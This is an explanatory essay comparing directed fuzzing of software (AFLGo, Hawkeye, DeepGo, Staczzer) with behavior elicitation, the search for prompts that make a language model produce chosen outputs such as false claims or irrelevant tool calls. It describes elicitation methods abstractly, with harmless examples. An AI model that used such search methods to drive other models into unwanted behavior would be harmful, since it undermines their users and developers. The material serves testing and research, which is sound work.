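# Directed Fuzzing as a Way to Find Specific Behaviors in Language Models

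## What are directed fuzzing and behavior elicitation, and why compare them?

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a tool called a fuzzer runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes and other failures. The term dates to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a tool that sent streams of random characters to UNIX utilities. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) counts fuzzing among the most widely deployed techniques for finding security holes and lists Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft among the companies that use it in development.

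Most fuzzers are built to run as much of a program's code as possible. In directed fuzzing, the tester first chooses a place in the program, and the fuzzer searches for an input that makes execution reach it. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Pham and colleagues, 2017) gave the field its present form by showing how to steer a fast fuzzer that uses only limited information about the program.

Behavior elicitation is a similar problem for language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. A model writes a response to a text called the prompt. A tester may want to know whether the model will ever make a particular false claim, write without stopping, or call a tool that is irrelevant to its task. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) defines behavior elicitation as the search for prompts that induce such chosen behaviors.

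Directed fuzzing and behavior elicitation both start with a wanted outcome and search for an input that causes it. This is harder than giving a program an input, or a model a prompt, and observing the result. Software testers have built many tools for this search, including measures of how close an input came to the outcome, rules for dividing effort among promising inputs, and solvers that compute an input directly. How much of this a tester of language models can use depends on whether the parts of a model really play the same roles as the parts of a program.

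### The greybox loop

Greybox fuzzers take lightweight measurements of each run, such as which parts of the code it executed. The best known is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), and most directed fuzzers are variations on its main loop. As Böhme and colleagues describe the loop, the tester supplies a few starting inputs, the first seeds. The fuzzer then repeats the following steps until time runs out.

1. Pick a seed from the pool. AFL works through a queue, essentially in the order in which the seeds arrived.
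2. Assign the seed its energy, the number of new inputs to make from it. AFL gives more to seeds that are short and run quickly.
3. Mutate the seed that many times: flip some bits, add a small number to a value, insert a block or delete one.
4. Run the program on each new input. Small pieces of code, which the compiler has inserted at the branches, record which branches the run took and roughly how often.
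5. If the program crashed, record the input in a separate set.
6. If the program did not crash but took a branch that no earlier input had taken, keep the input as a new seed. Discard everything else.

The last step matters most, as a toy example from the *Greybox Fuzzing* chapter of the online textbook The Fuzzing Book shows. A function of five statements raises an exception only if its input starts with "bad!", and it checks those four characters one at a time in nested if-statements. With 95 printable characters to choose from, a random four-character string has about a 1 in 81 million chance of matching. Starting from the seed "good", a fuzzer without step 6 tried 30,000 inputs and got as far as the second statement. With step 6, the fuzzer reached the fourth statement in the same number of inputs and almost the same time (0.36 seconds, compared with 0.34 without it). By then, the pool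 held "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u".

Each of these seeds has one more correct letter than the seed before it. A correct letter makes the function execute a new statement, so the fuzzer adds the input to the pool and then needs only one more lucky change to reach the next statement. It can therefore find the four characters one at a time instead of all at once, though in that run it was still one character short of triggering the exception. This works because the function checks each character in a separate statement. If it had compared all four in a single statement, a partly correct input would not have increased coverage, and the pool would still have contained only "good".

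### Control-flow graphs and call graphs

Greybox fuzzing as described so far has no destination. To give it one, the fuzzer needs some kind of map of the program, and compilers already produce two. Take this program, in which line 11 is the target:

```
 1  def main(s):
 2      if len(s) > 2:
 3          check(s)
 4      print("done")
 5  def check(s):
 6      if s[0] == "b":
 7          if s[1] == "a":
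 8              report(s)
 9  def report(s):
10      if s[2] == "d":
11          raise Exception()
```

A basic block is a branch-free stretch of code that execution enters at the top and leaves at the bottom. Blocks often span several lines, but in this example each line is its own block, except the three that begin with "def". Lines 3 and 4 are separate blocks because execution can also reach line 4 directly from line 2.

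In a function's control-flow graph, the nodes are basic blocks, and an arrow runs from one block to another wherever execution may pass directly from the first to the second. For `main`, the arrows run from 2 to 3, 2 to 4, and 3 to 4. In the call graph, the nodes are functions, and an arrow runs from each function to any function it calls. Here, ignoring built-in functions, the call graph is a chain from `main` to `check` to `report`.

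An execution trace is the path that one input takes through these graphs. The input "xyz" visits lines 2, 3, 6 and 4, and "bay" visits 2, 3, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 4. Neither reaches line 11 or crashes, but "bay" gets within one condition of the target, while "xyz" is three away. AFLGo, the directed fuzzer that Böhme and colleagues built on AFL, changes step 2 of the loop above by computing each seed's distance from the target and giving more energy to closer seeds.

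### Three kinds of fuzzer, and what the directed ones are for

Manès and colleagues sort fuzzers by how much they observe of each run. A blackbox fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs. This makes it simple to set up, but narrow conditions stop it. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) points out that unguided random changes are unlikely to satisfy such conditions.

A whitebox fuzzer analyzes the program itself. It usually does this through symbolic execution, which collects the conditions along a path into one formula and gives the formula to a constraint solver. For line 11, the formula requires an input longer than two characters whose first three are "b", "a" and "d", and a solver returns "bad" without guessing. Directed fuzzing began with tools of this kind because solving the formula for a path to the target produces an input that reaches it. But symbolic execution is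 slow. According to Böhme and colleagues, a greybox fuzzer can execute several orders of magnitude more inputs in the time symbolic execution needs to produce one.

Greybox fuzzers fall between blackbox and whitebox fuzzers and give up precision for speed. Manès and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are not strict, since some blackbox fuzzers collect a little information about their runs and whitebox fuzzers often use approximations.

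The case for aiming at all is that faults cluster. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a review of 42 directed greybox fuzzers and their near relatives, cite a finding that only 3% of the source files in the Firefox browser contained vulnerabilities. Often a tester also has a good idea of where to look:

- In patch testing, the targets are the lines that a change to the program has just touched. The Heartbleed flaw entered OpenSSL, an encryption library of almost half a million lines, in a change that added a little over 500, and it went unnoticed for two years. Böhme and colleagues argue that a fuzzer aimed at those 500 lines might have caught it at once.
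- In crash reproduction, a user's machine reports which functions were active when a program failed but, for privacy, leaves out the input. The developers aim the fuzzer at those functions to recover an input that fails in the same way.
- Static-analysis tools read code without running it and flag lines that look dangerous. Many warnings are false. An input that reaches the flagged line and triggers the fault settles the matter for that line.

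All of these fuzzers target a place in the code. Wang and colleagues also count fuzzers as directed if they look for a kind of misbehavior, such as excessive memory use, anywhere in the program. These fuzzers have no target location to measure a distance to, so they try to raise a score instead.

### What a language model computes

A language model predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the set of tokens it can use is its vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the running example from the *Introduction* to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write a response, the system picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model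 again on the longer text. A prompt is the text this process starts from.

The rule for picking the token, called decoding, matters a good deal for testing. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this makes the model deterministic, so the same prompt always yields the same response. Random sampling draws the token according to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" about one time in three, while greedy decoding would never pick it. A setting called the temperature controls how close sampling is to greedy decoding. The system divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

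The probability of a longer response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. If "the" has a probability of 0.77 once "all" is there, then the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general, for a prompt x and a response y made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

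Plain sampling gives every token a nonzero probability, so in principle any finite response can follow any prompt. Software testers ask whether execution can reach a given point in a program, but for a language model the answer to the equivalent question is always yes. Testers of language models therefore want to know how probable a response is, and whether some prompt makes it probable enough to matter.

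A language model computes internal activations as it turns a prompt into probabilities. Nearly all current models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector and information from earlier tokens to compute a result, which it adds back to the vector. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes this running sum as a stream. The activations are the values of these vectors, and of others inside the layers, for a particular text. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of a family of models with downloadable weights, has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers. Counting only one vector per layer, that is about two million numbers for every token, whereas AFL keeps its whole coverage record of a run in 64 kilobytes.

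### Behavior elicitation as a search problem

Li and colleagues state the problem in two forms. In string elicitation the tester fixes the exact response y and looks for the prompt that makes it most probable:

x* = argmax over x of p(y | x).

Their harmless example is the string "over the lazy dog". One prompt that works asks the model to repeat those words, and another is "The quick brown fox jumps", which the model completes from memory. The first is a kind of cheat because it contains the answer, and a search that maximizes only p(y | x) tends to settle on prompts like it. Li and colleagues therefore add terms to their objective that reward variety and natural-sounding text, then train a second model, the investigator, to write the prompts. As in crash reproduction, the tester knows the outcome and has to find an input that produces it.

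Few behaviors worth testing for can be specified as one exact string. A false claim, for instance, can be worded in many ways. In the rubric form, the tester writes a condition the response must meet, and a judge decides whether it does. Li and colleagues write the condition as a question and an answer, such as "Why do veins appear blue?" and "due to deoxygenated blood", which is a common misconception. A second language model acts as the judge and estimates the probability that the response y gives this answer. The search looks for prompts that raise this estimate.

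A single formula covers both forms. Write J(y) = 1 if the judge accepts the response y, and 0 if not. The tester then wants the prompt x that maximizes

P(J(y) = 1), where y is a response drawn from p(· | x).

String elicitation is the special case in which the judge accepts only one string. The tester can then compute the string's probability directly by multiplying token probabilities, which gives a graded score even for prompts that come nowhere near producing the string. This is impossible with a rubric because the probability is a sum over every acceptable wording, so the tester has to generate responses and have them judged. For their rubric objective, Li and colleagues generate one response per prompt by greedy decoding, which is repeatable and takes little compute. But a prompt that elicits the false claim in a third of sampled responses can then look exactly like one that never elicits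 it, just as "all" hides "the" in the example above.

Trying every prompt is out of the question. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) lists the vocabulary of Llama 3 at 128,256 tokens. A prompt of 20 tokens, roughly 80 characters of English, then has

128,256²⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁰²

possible values. A machine that had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have got through about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. With the 200,019 tokens of OpenAI's GPT-4o the total rises to about 10¹⁰⁶.

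The size of these numbers matters less than it seems. A file of 1,000 bytes has around 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible values, yet fuzzers routinely find files of that size that crash programs. Many different prompts can also produce the same response, so the search is rarely for a single prompt. The toy function was tractable because it rewarded each correct letter separately. The size of the space would be no great obstacle for language models either, if something in the model gave a comparable sign of partial success.

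### Which parts correspond

Some parts of the two problems correspond directly. A prompt is like a program's input because the tester can choose and change it freely. Generating a response with greedy decoding is like running an ordinary program because the same input gives the same result. If the response is sampled, however, the same prompt can give different responses, so one run without the behavior is only weak evidence that the prompt can't elicit it.

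The judge serves the same purpose as the crash detector in fuzzing. Manès and colleagues call the general form of such a detector a bug oracle, which they define as a program that determines whether an execution violates a given policy. A judge that compares the response with a fixed string fits that definition exactly. A language model that applies a rubric fits it less well because it makes mistakes, and a search that maximizes its verdict will also find responses that it misjudges.

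The target is harder to compare. In the small program it is line 11, and the graphs show every route there. Nobody can locate the false claim about veins inside a model, let alone map the routes to it from the prompt. Elicitation is closer to the second group in Wang and colleagues' review, the fuzzers that raise a score. Some targets have an obvious score, such as response length for runaway output. For a fixed string, the score can be p(y | x), but it is far from clear that a prompt that raises this probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion is a step toward one that works. For a tool call or a false fact, the only score is often the judge's yes or no.

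The comparison is weakest for the execution trace, which greybox fuzzing depends on most. A trace records which code ran, so a fuzzer can tell definitively when an input takes a new branch. In a dense transformer such as Llama 3, every layer runs on every token, so a list of the parts that ran is the same for all prompts of equal length. The activations differ for practically every new prompt, so a fuzzer that kept each input with new activations would keep nearly everything. Someone therefore has to decide which differences count. One family of proposals, neuron coverage, counts, for example, which of the network's units have exceeded a threshold. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) tries using such criteria to guide the fuzzing of a language model. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026)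 goes further, arguing that fuzzing language models requires new designs for input generation, behavior monitoring and seed scheduling, which make up most of the fuzzing loop.

| Directed fuzzing | Behavior elicitation | How well the pairing holds |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | Exact |
| Run of the program | Generation of a response | Exact with greedy decoding; with sampling, each run is one random draw |
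| Crash detector | Judge | Exact for a fixed string; in doubt for a rubric, because the judge can err |
| Target location | Target behavior | In doubt: a behavior has no known place in the model |
| Distance in the program's graphs | Probability of the target string, or another score | In doubt: a better score may not lead toward a prompt that works |
| Execution trace | Internal activations | In doubt: every layer runs on every prompt, and nearly every prompt gives new values |

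## How does a directed fuzzer measure distance and divide its effort?

AFLGo does almost all of its distance calculation while compiling the program, so fuzzing stays nearly as fast as with AFL. It calculates distance first for functions, then for basic blocks, then for seeds.

### Distances for functions and blocks

The distance from one function to another is the number of arrows on the shortest path between them in the call graph. In the small program above, `report` contains the target, so its distance is 0. `check` is at distance 1 and `main` at 2.

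With a single target, nothing more is needed at this level. But in patch testing a change may touch lines in dozens of functions, and AFLGo then has to combine several distances into one. Böhme and colleagues do this by adding up the inverses and inverting the sum:

d(f) = 1 / (1/d(f, t₁) + 1/d(f, t₂) + …),

where the sum covers only the target functions that f can reach. A function that can reach none of them has no distance.

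The distance formula uses inverses so that a function right next to one target counts as closer than a function midway from both. Suppose one function is 1 call from the first target and 3 calls from the second, while another is 2 calls from each. The arithmetic mean is 2 for both. With inverses, the first function's distance is 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4 and the second's is 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1.

Böhme and colleagues call this a harmonic mean, but their printed formula omits the multiplication by the number of targets, which would give 1.5 and 2 here. Including it doesn't change the order in this example, but it can when functions reach different numbers of targets. Under the printed formula, a function that is 3 calls from each of two targets has a distance of 1.5, while a function that is 2 calls from a single target has a distance of 2. The second function counts as farther away even though it is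 closer to its target.

The distance of a basic block depends on what the block does:

- A target block has distance 0.
- A block that calls a function from which a target is reachable gets 10 times that function's distance. If it calls several such functions, the smallest distance counts.
- For any other block, AFLGo counts the steps through the control-flow graph to a calling block of this type and adds that block's distance. If there are several calling blocks, it combines the results with inverses again. In the function that contains the target, the steps can also lead to the target itself.

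In the example, line 3 calls `check`, whose function distance is 1, so line 3 gets a distance of 10. Line 2 is one step earlier and gets 11. Line 4 runs after the call and has no route to the target, so it has no distance. In `check`, line 8 calls `report`, whose function distance is 0, so line 8 gets 0, the same distance as the target, although the third character still has to be "d". Lines 7 and 6 get 1 and 2, and line 10, one step before the target, gets 1.

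The constant 10 roughly accounts for the blocks that a run must cross inside each function on the way. Böhme and colleagues first tried the exact alternative, a single graph of all the blocks in the program. Building it took several hours, and computing the distances could take several more. The current method takes a few minutes. For n functions with m blocks each, it needs on the order of n² + nm² operations instead of n²m². With 1,000 functions of 50 blocks, this reduces the count from 2.5 billion to 3.5 million.

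### From blocks to seeds

A seed's distance is the mean of the block distances along its run, leaving out blocks that have none. The compiled program tracks this in 16 extra bytes of memory, 8 for the running total and 8 for the number of blocks. For "xyz", the mean is (11 + 10 + 2)/3, or about 7.7. For "bay", which got further and so should have a smaller distance, it is (11 + 10 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1)/6, or about 4.2.

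A mean of 4.2 might be excellent in one program and poor in another, so AFLGo rescales the distances to run from 0 for the closest seed in the pool to 1 for the farthest:

d = (seed's distance − smallest distance) / (largest distance − smallest distance).

Suppose the pool for a larger program holds three seeds. Seed A runs through blocks at distances 12, 11 and 10; seed B at 12, 11, 10, 2 and 1; and seed C at 12, 13 and 14. Their mean distances are 11, 7.2 and 13. After rescaling, B is at 0, C is at 1, and A is at (11 − 7.2)/(13 − 7.2), or about 0.66.

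### The annealing schedule

AFLGo starts by treating all seeds alike and favors the close ones more and more as time passes. It doesn't spend all its effort on B from the start because the closest seed may be stuck at a condition that no input on its route can satisfy, while a longer route from another seed is open. This gradual shift comes from simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal, in which a "temperature" T falls over time and the search becomes greedier.

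The tester chooses a time tₓ at which the search should have become nearly greedy. After t minutes, the temperature is

T = 20^(−t/tₓ),

which starts at 1 and reaches 0.05 at tₓ. AFLGo then computes a value p between 0 and 1 for each seed:

p = (1 − d)(1 − T) + 0.5T.

Finally, it multiplies the energy that AFL would have given the seed by 2^(10p − 5).

Substituting p into the exponent makes the rule easier to read. The exponent becomes 5(1 − T)(1 − 2d). A seed halfway between the closest and the farthest always keeps its normal energy. Closer seeds get more and farther ones less, up to limits of 32 times and 1/32 of normal. With tₓ set to 40 minutes, the three seeds get the following multiples of their normal energy:

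| Seed | Mean distance | Rescaled distance d | At the start | After 10 minutes | After 40 minutes | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| B | 7.2 | 0 | 1 | 6.2 | 27 | 32 |
| C | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

After a quarter of the chosen time, B's multiple is already almost 40 times C's. But these multiples depend on the rest of the pool. If the fuzzer now finds a seed with a mean distance of 3, B moves from 0 to 0.42 on the rescaled range, and its multiple after 10 minutes drops from 6.2 to 1.3, even though B's own run has not changed. The new seed gets the extra effort instead.

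AFLGo changes how many inputs it makes from a seed, but it still picks seeds in AFL's order, so a new seed very close to the target may go unused for a long time. The distances come from the program's graphs, but the schedule uses only one number per seed and would work the same way with a score from any other source.

### AFLGo against AFL

Böhme and colleagues compared how well AFLGo and AFL reproduce crashes. They used three known bugs in LibPNG, an image library, and seven in Binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs. They ran each fuzzer 20 times per bug, for up to eight hours per run, and gave AFLGo the functions named in the crash report as targets.

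On LibPNG, AFLGo was about 3 to 11 times faster. The average time to find each of the three bugs fell from 18 minutes to 6, from three hours to 40 minutes, and from 4 minutes 34 seconds to 26 seconds. On Binutils, AFLGo was usually 1.5 to 2 times faster, but it was slower on two of the seven bugs: one that both fuzzers find in about a minute, and one that neither found in more than seven of its 20 runs.

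It isn't clear how much of this speedup comes from the schedule. Böhme and colleagues set tₓ to seven hours in this experiment. By their formulas, the closest seed in the pool gets only about 1% more energy than normal after 26 seconds, which can hardly explain a tenfold speedup. It gets 16% more after 6 minutes. Distance makes a large difference only at 40 minutes, when the seed gets 2.4 times its normal energy. The same doubt applies to Heartbleed, which AFLGo found in 19 minutes on average, while Katch, a patch-testing tool that uses symbolic execution, failed to find it in a day. There tₓ was 20 hours, so the closest seed was getting at most 1.2 times its normal energy by then.

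Some of AFLGo's advantage may come from another change. In *Hawkeye* (2018), which describes a directed fuzzer of the same name, Chen, Xue and colleagues note that AFLGo skips AFL's systematic mutations and makes only random ones. If AFL was still working through the systematic mutations in Böhme and colleagues' comparison, AFLGo would have had a head start unrelated to distance.

### Where the mean misleads

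Chen and colleagues also found that AFLGo's measure ranks seeds in the wrong order for a bug in `nm`, one of the Binutils programs. In simplified form, the program crashes when execution passes through functions a, b, c and d and then reaches the target function T. A shorter route through a and e also reaches T but does not cause the crash. A third run goes through a, e and f and never reaches T.

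Counting calls along the shortest route to T, the distances are 2 for a, 3 for b, 2 for c, 1 for d, 1 for e and 0 for T, and f has none. The means are then:

- crashing run: (2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/5 = 1.6
- harmless run that reaches T: (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1
- run that misses T: (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5

The run that misses the target ranks ahead of the one that crashes the program, because the crash depends on the detour through b, c and d, which raises the mean distance. AFLGo averages over blocks rather than functions, but the effect is the same. Neither AFL nor AFLGo reproduced this crash in ten 24-hour fuzzing runs.

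Loops can distort the mean too. The instructions that add up the distances run every time a block does, so a block inside a loop counts once per pass. If the first block of seed B above, at distance 12, runs 100 times, B's mean rises from 7.2 to 11.8, and seed A ranks ahead of B even though A never got as close to the target.

C programs often make indirect calls, where the program works out only at run time which function to call. AFLGo's call graph leaves these out. Chen and colleagues found that 449 of the 1,018 calls in LibPNG were indirect. If d and e called T indirectly, no function except T would have a distance, and the fuzzer would have nothing to guide it toward T. In Böhme and colleagues' own patch-testing experiment, more than half of the changed blocks could be reached only through indirect calls or jumps.

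Hawkeye fills these gaps by analyzing which functions each indirect call could reach. This took about 12 minutes for the largest program that Chen and colleagues tested and no more than five seconds for the others. Hawkeye also stops treating all direct calls as equal. It assigns a shorter distance when one function calls another from several places, especially in different branches, because a run is then more likely to make the call. With the settings Chen and colleagues used, a call that appears once has a distance of 2.25, and one that appears in both branches of an if-statement has a distance of 1.56.

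The more important change is a second score that does not penalize long routes. Hawkeye lists all functions that can lead to the target, which in the example are a, b, c, d, e and T, and checks how many of them a run visited:

similarity = (sum of 1/d(f) over the listed functions that the run visited) / (number of functions that are on the list, in the run, or both).

The formula is undefined for T itself, whose distance is 0. If we leave that term out and give every call a length of 1, the crashing run scores 0.39 and the other two score at most 0.25. Hawkeye rescales the similarity to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by 1 − d, so a seed needs both a short distance and high similarity to get a lot of energy. This reduces the bias toward short routes but doesn't remove it. The seed with the largest mean distance in the pool has 1 − d = 0, so it scores 0 however similar its route is.

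Hawkeye also moves promising new seeds to the front of the queue. Once a seed reaches the target function, Hawkeye raises the share of small mutations from 10% to 50% to avoid losing the path to that function. With these changes, it reproduced the `nm` crash in three of ten runs. On one bug in MJS, a small JavaScript engine, it cut the average time from about 3.5 hours to half an hour and succeeded in seven of eight runs, compared with two of eight for AFLGo. On another MJS bug, Hawkeye, AFLGo and plain AFL took about the same time, with AFL slightly ahead.

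Chen and colleagues also built a hybrid that uses Hawkeye's distances but otherwise works like AFLGo, which shows what Hawkeye's other changes contribute. The hybrid reached two hard-to-reach lines in libjpeg and FreeType almost as fast as Hawkeye, within 4% on average. But it took 1.8 times as long as Hawkeye to trigger one of the crashes in Oniguruma, a text-matching library. So the changes to scheduling and mutation seem to help more with triggering a fault than with reaching the line.

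### Does a better formula help?

Another response is to make the distances more exact. The constant 10 is the same for a function of three blocks and one of three hundred, and Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *HF-DGF* that the error grows with every function on the way to a deep target. Their fuzzer works backward from the target and counts the steps from the start of each function to the call that leads onward. It then averages only the blocks at the edge of the code that can lead to the target, so the ordinary blocks along the way no longer dilute the average. They report average speedups of 5.8 times over AFLGo and 5.1 times over AFL on 41 known bugs. But their fuzzer also tracks how data flows toward the target and measures far less of the program during each run, so the speedup doesn't come from the distances alone.

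In *An Empirical Study on the Distance Metric in Guiding Directed Grey-box Fuzzing*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) changed only AFLGo's distance measure to isolate its effect. They tried three ways of combining distances (the arithmetic mean, the harmonic mean and the distance to the closest target) and three levels of detail, from counting only calls to counting every block. They tested on six known bugs, with ten 24-hour runs for each version.

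The arithmetic mean was on average 1.5 times as fast as the harmonic mean that Böhme and colleagues had argued for, but results varied so much between runs that none of the differences was statistically significant. The two finer measures were only 4% and 6% faster on average than counting calls.

This is weaker evidence against distance than it may seem. Six bugs and ten runs can easily miss a real difference. Wen and colleagues also set tₓ to 21 hours, and the easiest bug took only about half an hour to find. By then the schedule gave the closest seed at most 1.3 times its normal energy, so even a perfect measure could not have helped much. Distance had plenty of influence on the bugs that took many hours, but there was still no clear winner.

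Tracing each crashing input back through its ancestors showed that most had seven or fewer generations behind them. The distance went up and down between generations rather than falling steadily. The crashing input's parent was seldom the closest seed in the pool, and more often was somewhat farther away. AFLGo therefore gave the most energy to seeds that were usually not the ones about to produce a crash.

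Wen and colleagues also examined all the new inputs generated from these ancestors. A new input's distance was on average 13% smaller than its parent's, and the median reduction was only 5%. Most inputs got closer to the target, but by so little that distance barely distinguishes useful changes from useless ones. AFLGo uses AFL's mutations unchanged, and these ignore where the target is, so better distances can improve which seed it chooses but not how it mutates that seed.

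### Learning which changes lead somewhere

All of these formulas count steps in a graph, and they count every step equally, whether its condition is easy or hard to satisfy. In the small program, the tests at lines 2 and 6 each count as one step. Nearly any input passes the test at line 2, which only requires more than two characters, but only about 1 in 95 random printable characters passes the test at line 6.

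*DeepGo* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses past runs to estimate how hard a branch is to take. If n runs have reached a condition and none has taken its unexplored branch, the fuzzer estimates the chance of taking that branch as 1/(n + 1), so 999 failures give a chance of 1 in 1,000. DeepGo combines this estimate with the seed's distance, its speed and whether AFL has marked it as useful to give each seed a value. When a mutation leads from one path to another, the reward is the change in value.

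The fuzzer can't try every possible change to every seed, so DeepGo tries to predict what untried changes would do. It records which path a seed took, which byte changed, which path the new input took and what the reward was, then trains six neural networks on these records to make the predictions. A reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial which actions bring the most reward, uses both real and predicted results to choose which bytes to change. It aims for the largest total reward over a series of changes, with later rewards counting for less. This matters given Wen and colleagues' family trees, because a change that increases the distance can still be worth making if it leads to a better route. DeepGo repeats this cycle about every 20 minutes and also adjusts which seeds it picks, how much energy they get and which kinds of mutation it applies.

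Lin and colleagues tested DeepGo on 80 target lines in 20 programs, with five 24-hour runs for each target. DeepGo reached 73 of the targets, and AFLGo reached 22. They report that DeepGo was 3.23 times as fast, but they counted each failure as 1,500 minutes, just over the time limit, so the real gap may well be larger. On 20 known bugs, DeepGo triggered 19 and AFLGo 14, and DeepGo was 2.61 times as fast. Its reward predictions were about 91% accurate on average. DeepGo needs an additional graphics processor to train its networks while the fuzzer runs.

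DeepGo has to learn all this again for each program from thousands of runs, whereas a person who read the code could often see immediately that a route is a dead end.

### Call stacks predicted by a language model

*Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) uses a language model to read the code. Its example is a bug in `cxxfilt`, a Binutils program that turns the encoded function names in compiled C++ code back into readable ones. In the paper's simplified version, the program takes a name and a true-or-false flag, and it crashes if a certain function receives a name that starts with a very large number. Two routes lead to that function. If the flag is true, the name can start with anything. If the flag is false, an earlier check ensures that the name doesn't start with a digit, so the crash can't happen.

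One seed has the name "Alice" and the flag set to true, and another has "_GLOBAL_Bob" and the flag set to false. The first needs only a number at the front of the name, while the second needs both that and a different flag. Yet the dead-end route is one block shorter. Zhang and Zhang calculate an average distance of 5.75 for the first seed and 5.64 for the second, so AFLGo would wrongly favor the second. They also tried two newer measures, one of them based on the flow of data instead of the order of execution, and both ranked the seeds in the same wrong order. The graphs contain an arrow for every step that looks possible in the code, even if that step can never be part of a crash.

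Their fuzzer, Staczzer, replaces distance with a predicted call stack, which is the list of function calls still unfinished at the moment of the crash. In the example, it consists of the call at line 35, the call at line 21 and the crash at line 11. A seed's score is the number of these places its run visited. "Alice" scores 2 and "_GLOBAL_Bob" scores 1, so "Alice" now correctly ranks higher. Staczzer picks the seeds with the highest scores first and multiplies each seed's normal energy by its score divided by the average score in the pool. If the pool held only these two seeds, they would get 1.33 and 0.67 times their normal energy. This schedule changes energy much less than AFLGo's does, but it applies from the first minute.

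Zhang and Zhang compared guiding a fuzzer by the few calls in a call stack with guiding it by the full list of blocks in the crashing run, taken from inputs already known to cause the crashes. With the full lists, the fuzzer was only 1.23 times as fast as with the call stacks, and the difference was not statistically significant. A small mutation can change many blocks, so progress toward the full list is very uneven. The score fell at some point in 72% of the mutation sequences that led to a crash, compared with 26% when the fuzzer used call stacks. A coarser measure can therefore be a steadier guide, which fits Wen and colleagues' finding that extra detail in the distances helped so little.

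Call stacks are also much easier to predict than full lists of executed lines. Zhang and Zhang gave two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, the source code and the target location, and asked for either the call stack or every line on the way to the crash. The agents' F1 scores, which would be 1 for a perfect answer and are lower when items are missing or wrong, were a little over 0.7 for call stacks and about 0.2 for full lists of lines.

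The predictions were accurate enough to speed up the search. On 41 known bugs, with 40 runs each, Staczzer was on average 2.1 to 3.1 times as fast as the five fuzzers Zhang and Zhang compared it with, including the time for the predictions. It triggered 29 of the bugs in more than half of its runs, compared with 22 for AFLGo and 23 for plain AFL. AFLGo was also slower than AFL on average, partly because Zhang and Zhang counted the time it spends computing distances.

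The prediction seems to account for most of the gain. When Zhang and Zhang replaced the predicted stack with every call that could lead to the target according to the call graph, the fuzzer was only marginally faster than AFL. But it is hard to tell how much of the model's success comes from understanding the code. The model may have seen some of the call stacks during training, since the 41 bugs date from 2016 to 2020 and have public reports. Staczzer also found ten new vulnerabilities in a recent version of Binutils, which the model can't have remembered, but they didn't run the other fuzzers on those.

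Staczzer also follows only one call stack per target. In Chen and colleagues' example, two stacks lead to the target T, and only the longer one ends in a crash. If the model predicted the shorter one, Staczzer would keep steering toward that stack, which doesn't crash.

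## How do fuzzers pass conditions that random changes almost never meet?

A good seed brings the fuzzer up to a condition, but the fuzzer still has to produce an input that satisfies it. Suppose a program reads four bytes and continues only if they equal one particular value:

```
if value == 0xDEADBEEF:
    target()
```

Four bytes can hold 2³² different values, about 4.3 billion. A wrong guess shows only that it was wrong, so random guessing takes 4.3 billion tries on average. At 1,000 runs per second, that is 50 days.

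If the program instead checks the four bytes one after another in nested if-statements, like the function that looked for "bad!", the fuzzer can find them one at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so this takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or about a second. The program still accepts only one of 4.3 billion values, but the fuzzer now gets feedback after each correct byte, so the possibilities for each byte add up instead of multiplying. For eight bytes, the maximum is 2,048 tries with this partial feedback and 2⁶⁴ with all-or-nothing feedback.

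A compiler can turn the first version into the second. In a July 2016 post to AFL's mailing list, *Make AFL-fuzzing wide constants more viable with another llvm pass*, lukas... (2016) suggested splitting wide comparisons into single-byte ones, which makes the program somewhat slower and the coverage record fuller. Three weeks later, laf.... (2016), in *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations*, announced a tool that rewrites comparisons this way. AFL++, a widely used successor to AFL, includes the method as its *laf-intel instrumentation*. The method only helps if each byte of the compared value depends on its own part of the input. If the value is a checksum of the whole file, changing any byte of the file can change several bytes of the checksum, so the fuzzer can't fix them one at a time.

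### Symbolic execution and Heartbleed

Symbolic execution computes a value that meets the condition instead of guessing one. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL is a useful example. The change that introduced the flaw added a "heartbeat" feature, in which one computer sends a short message and the other sends the contents back. Each message includes the length of its contents, and the new code copied that many bytes into the reply without checking that the length was correct. An attacker could therefore send one byte, give its length as 64 kilobytes, and get back almost 64 kilobytes of whatever private data was next to it in memory.

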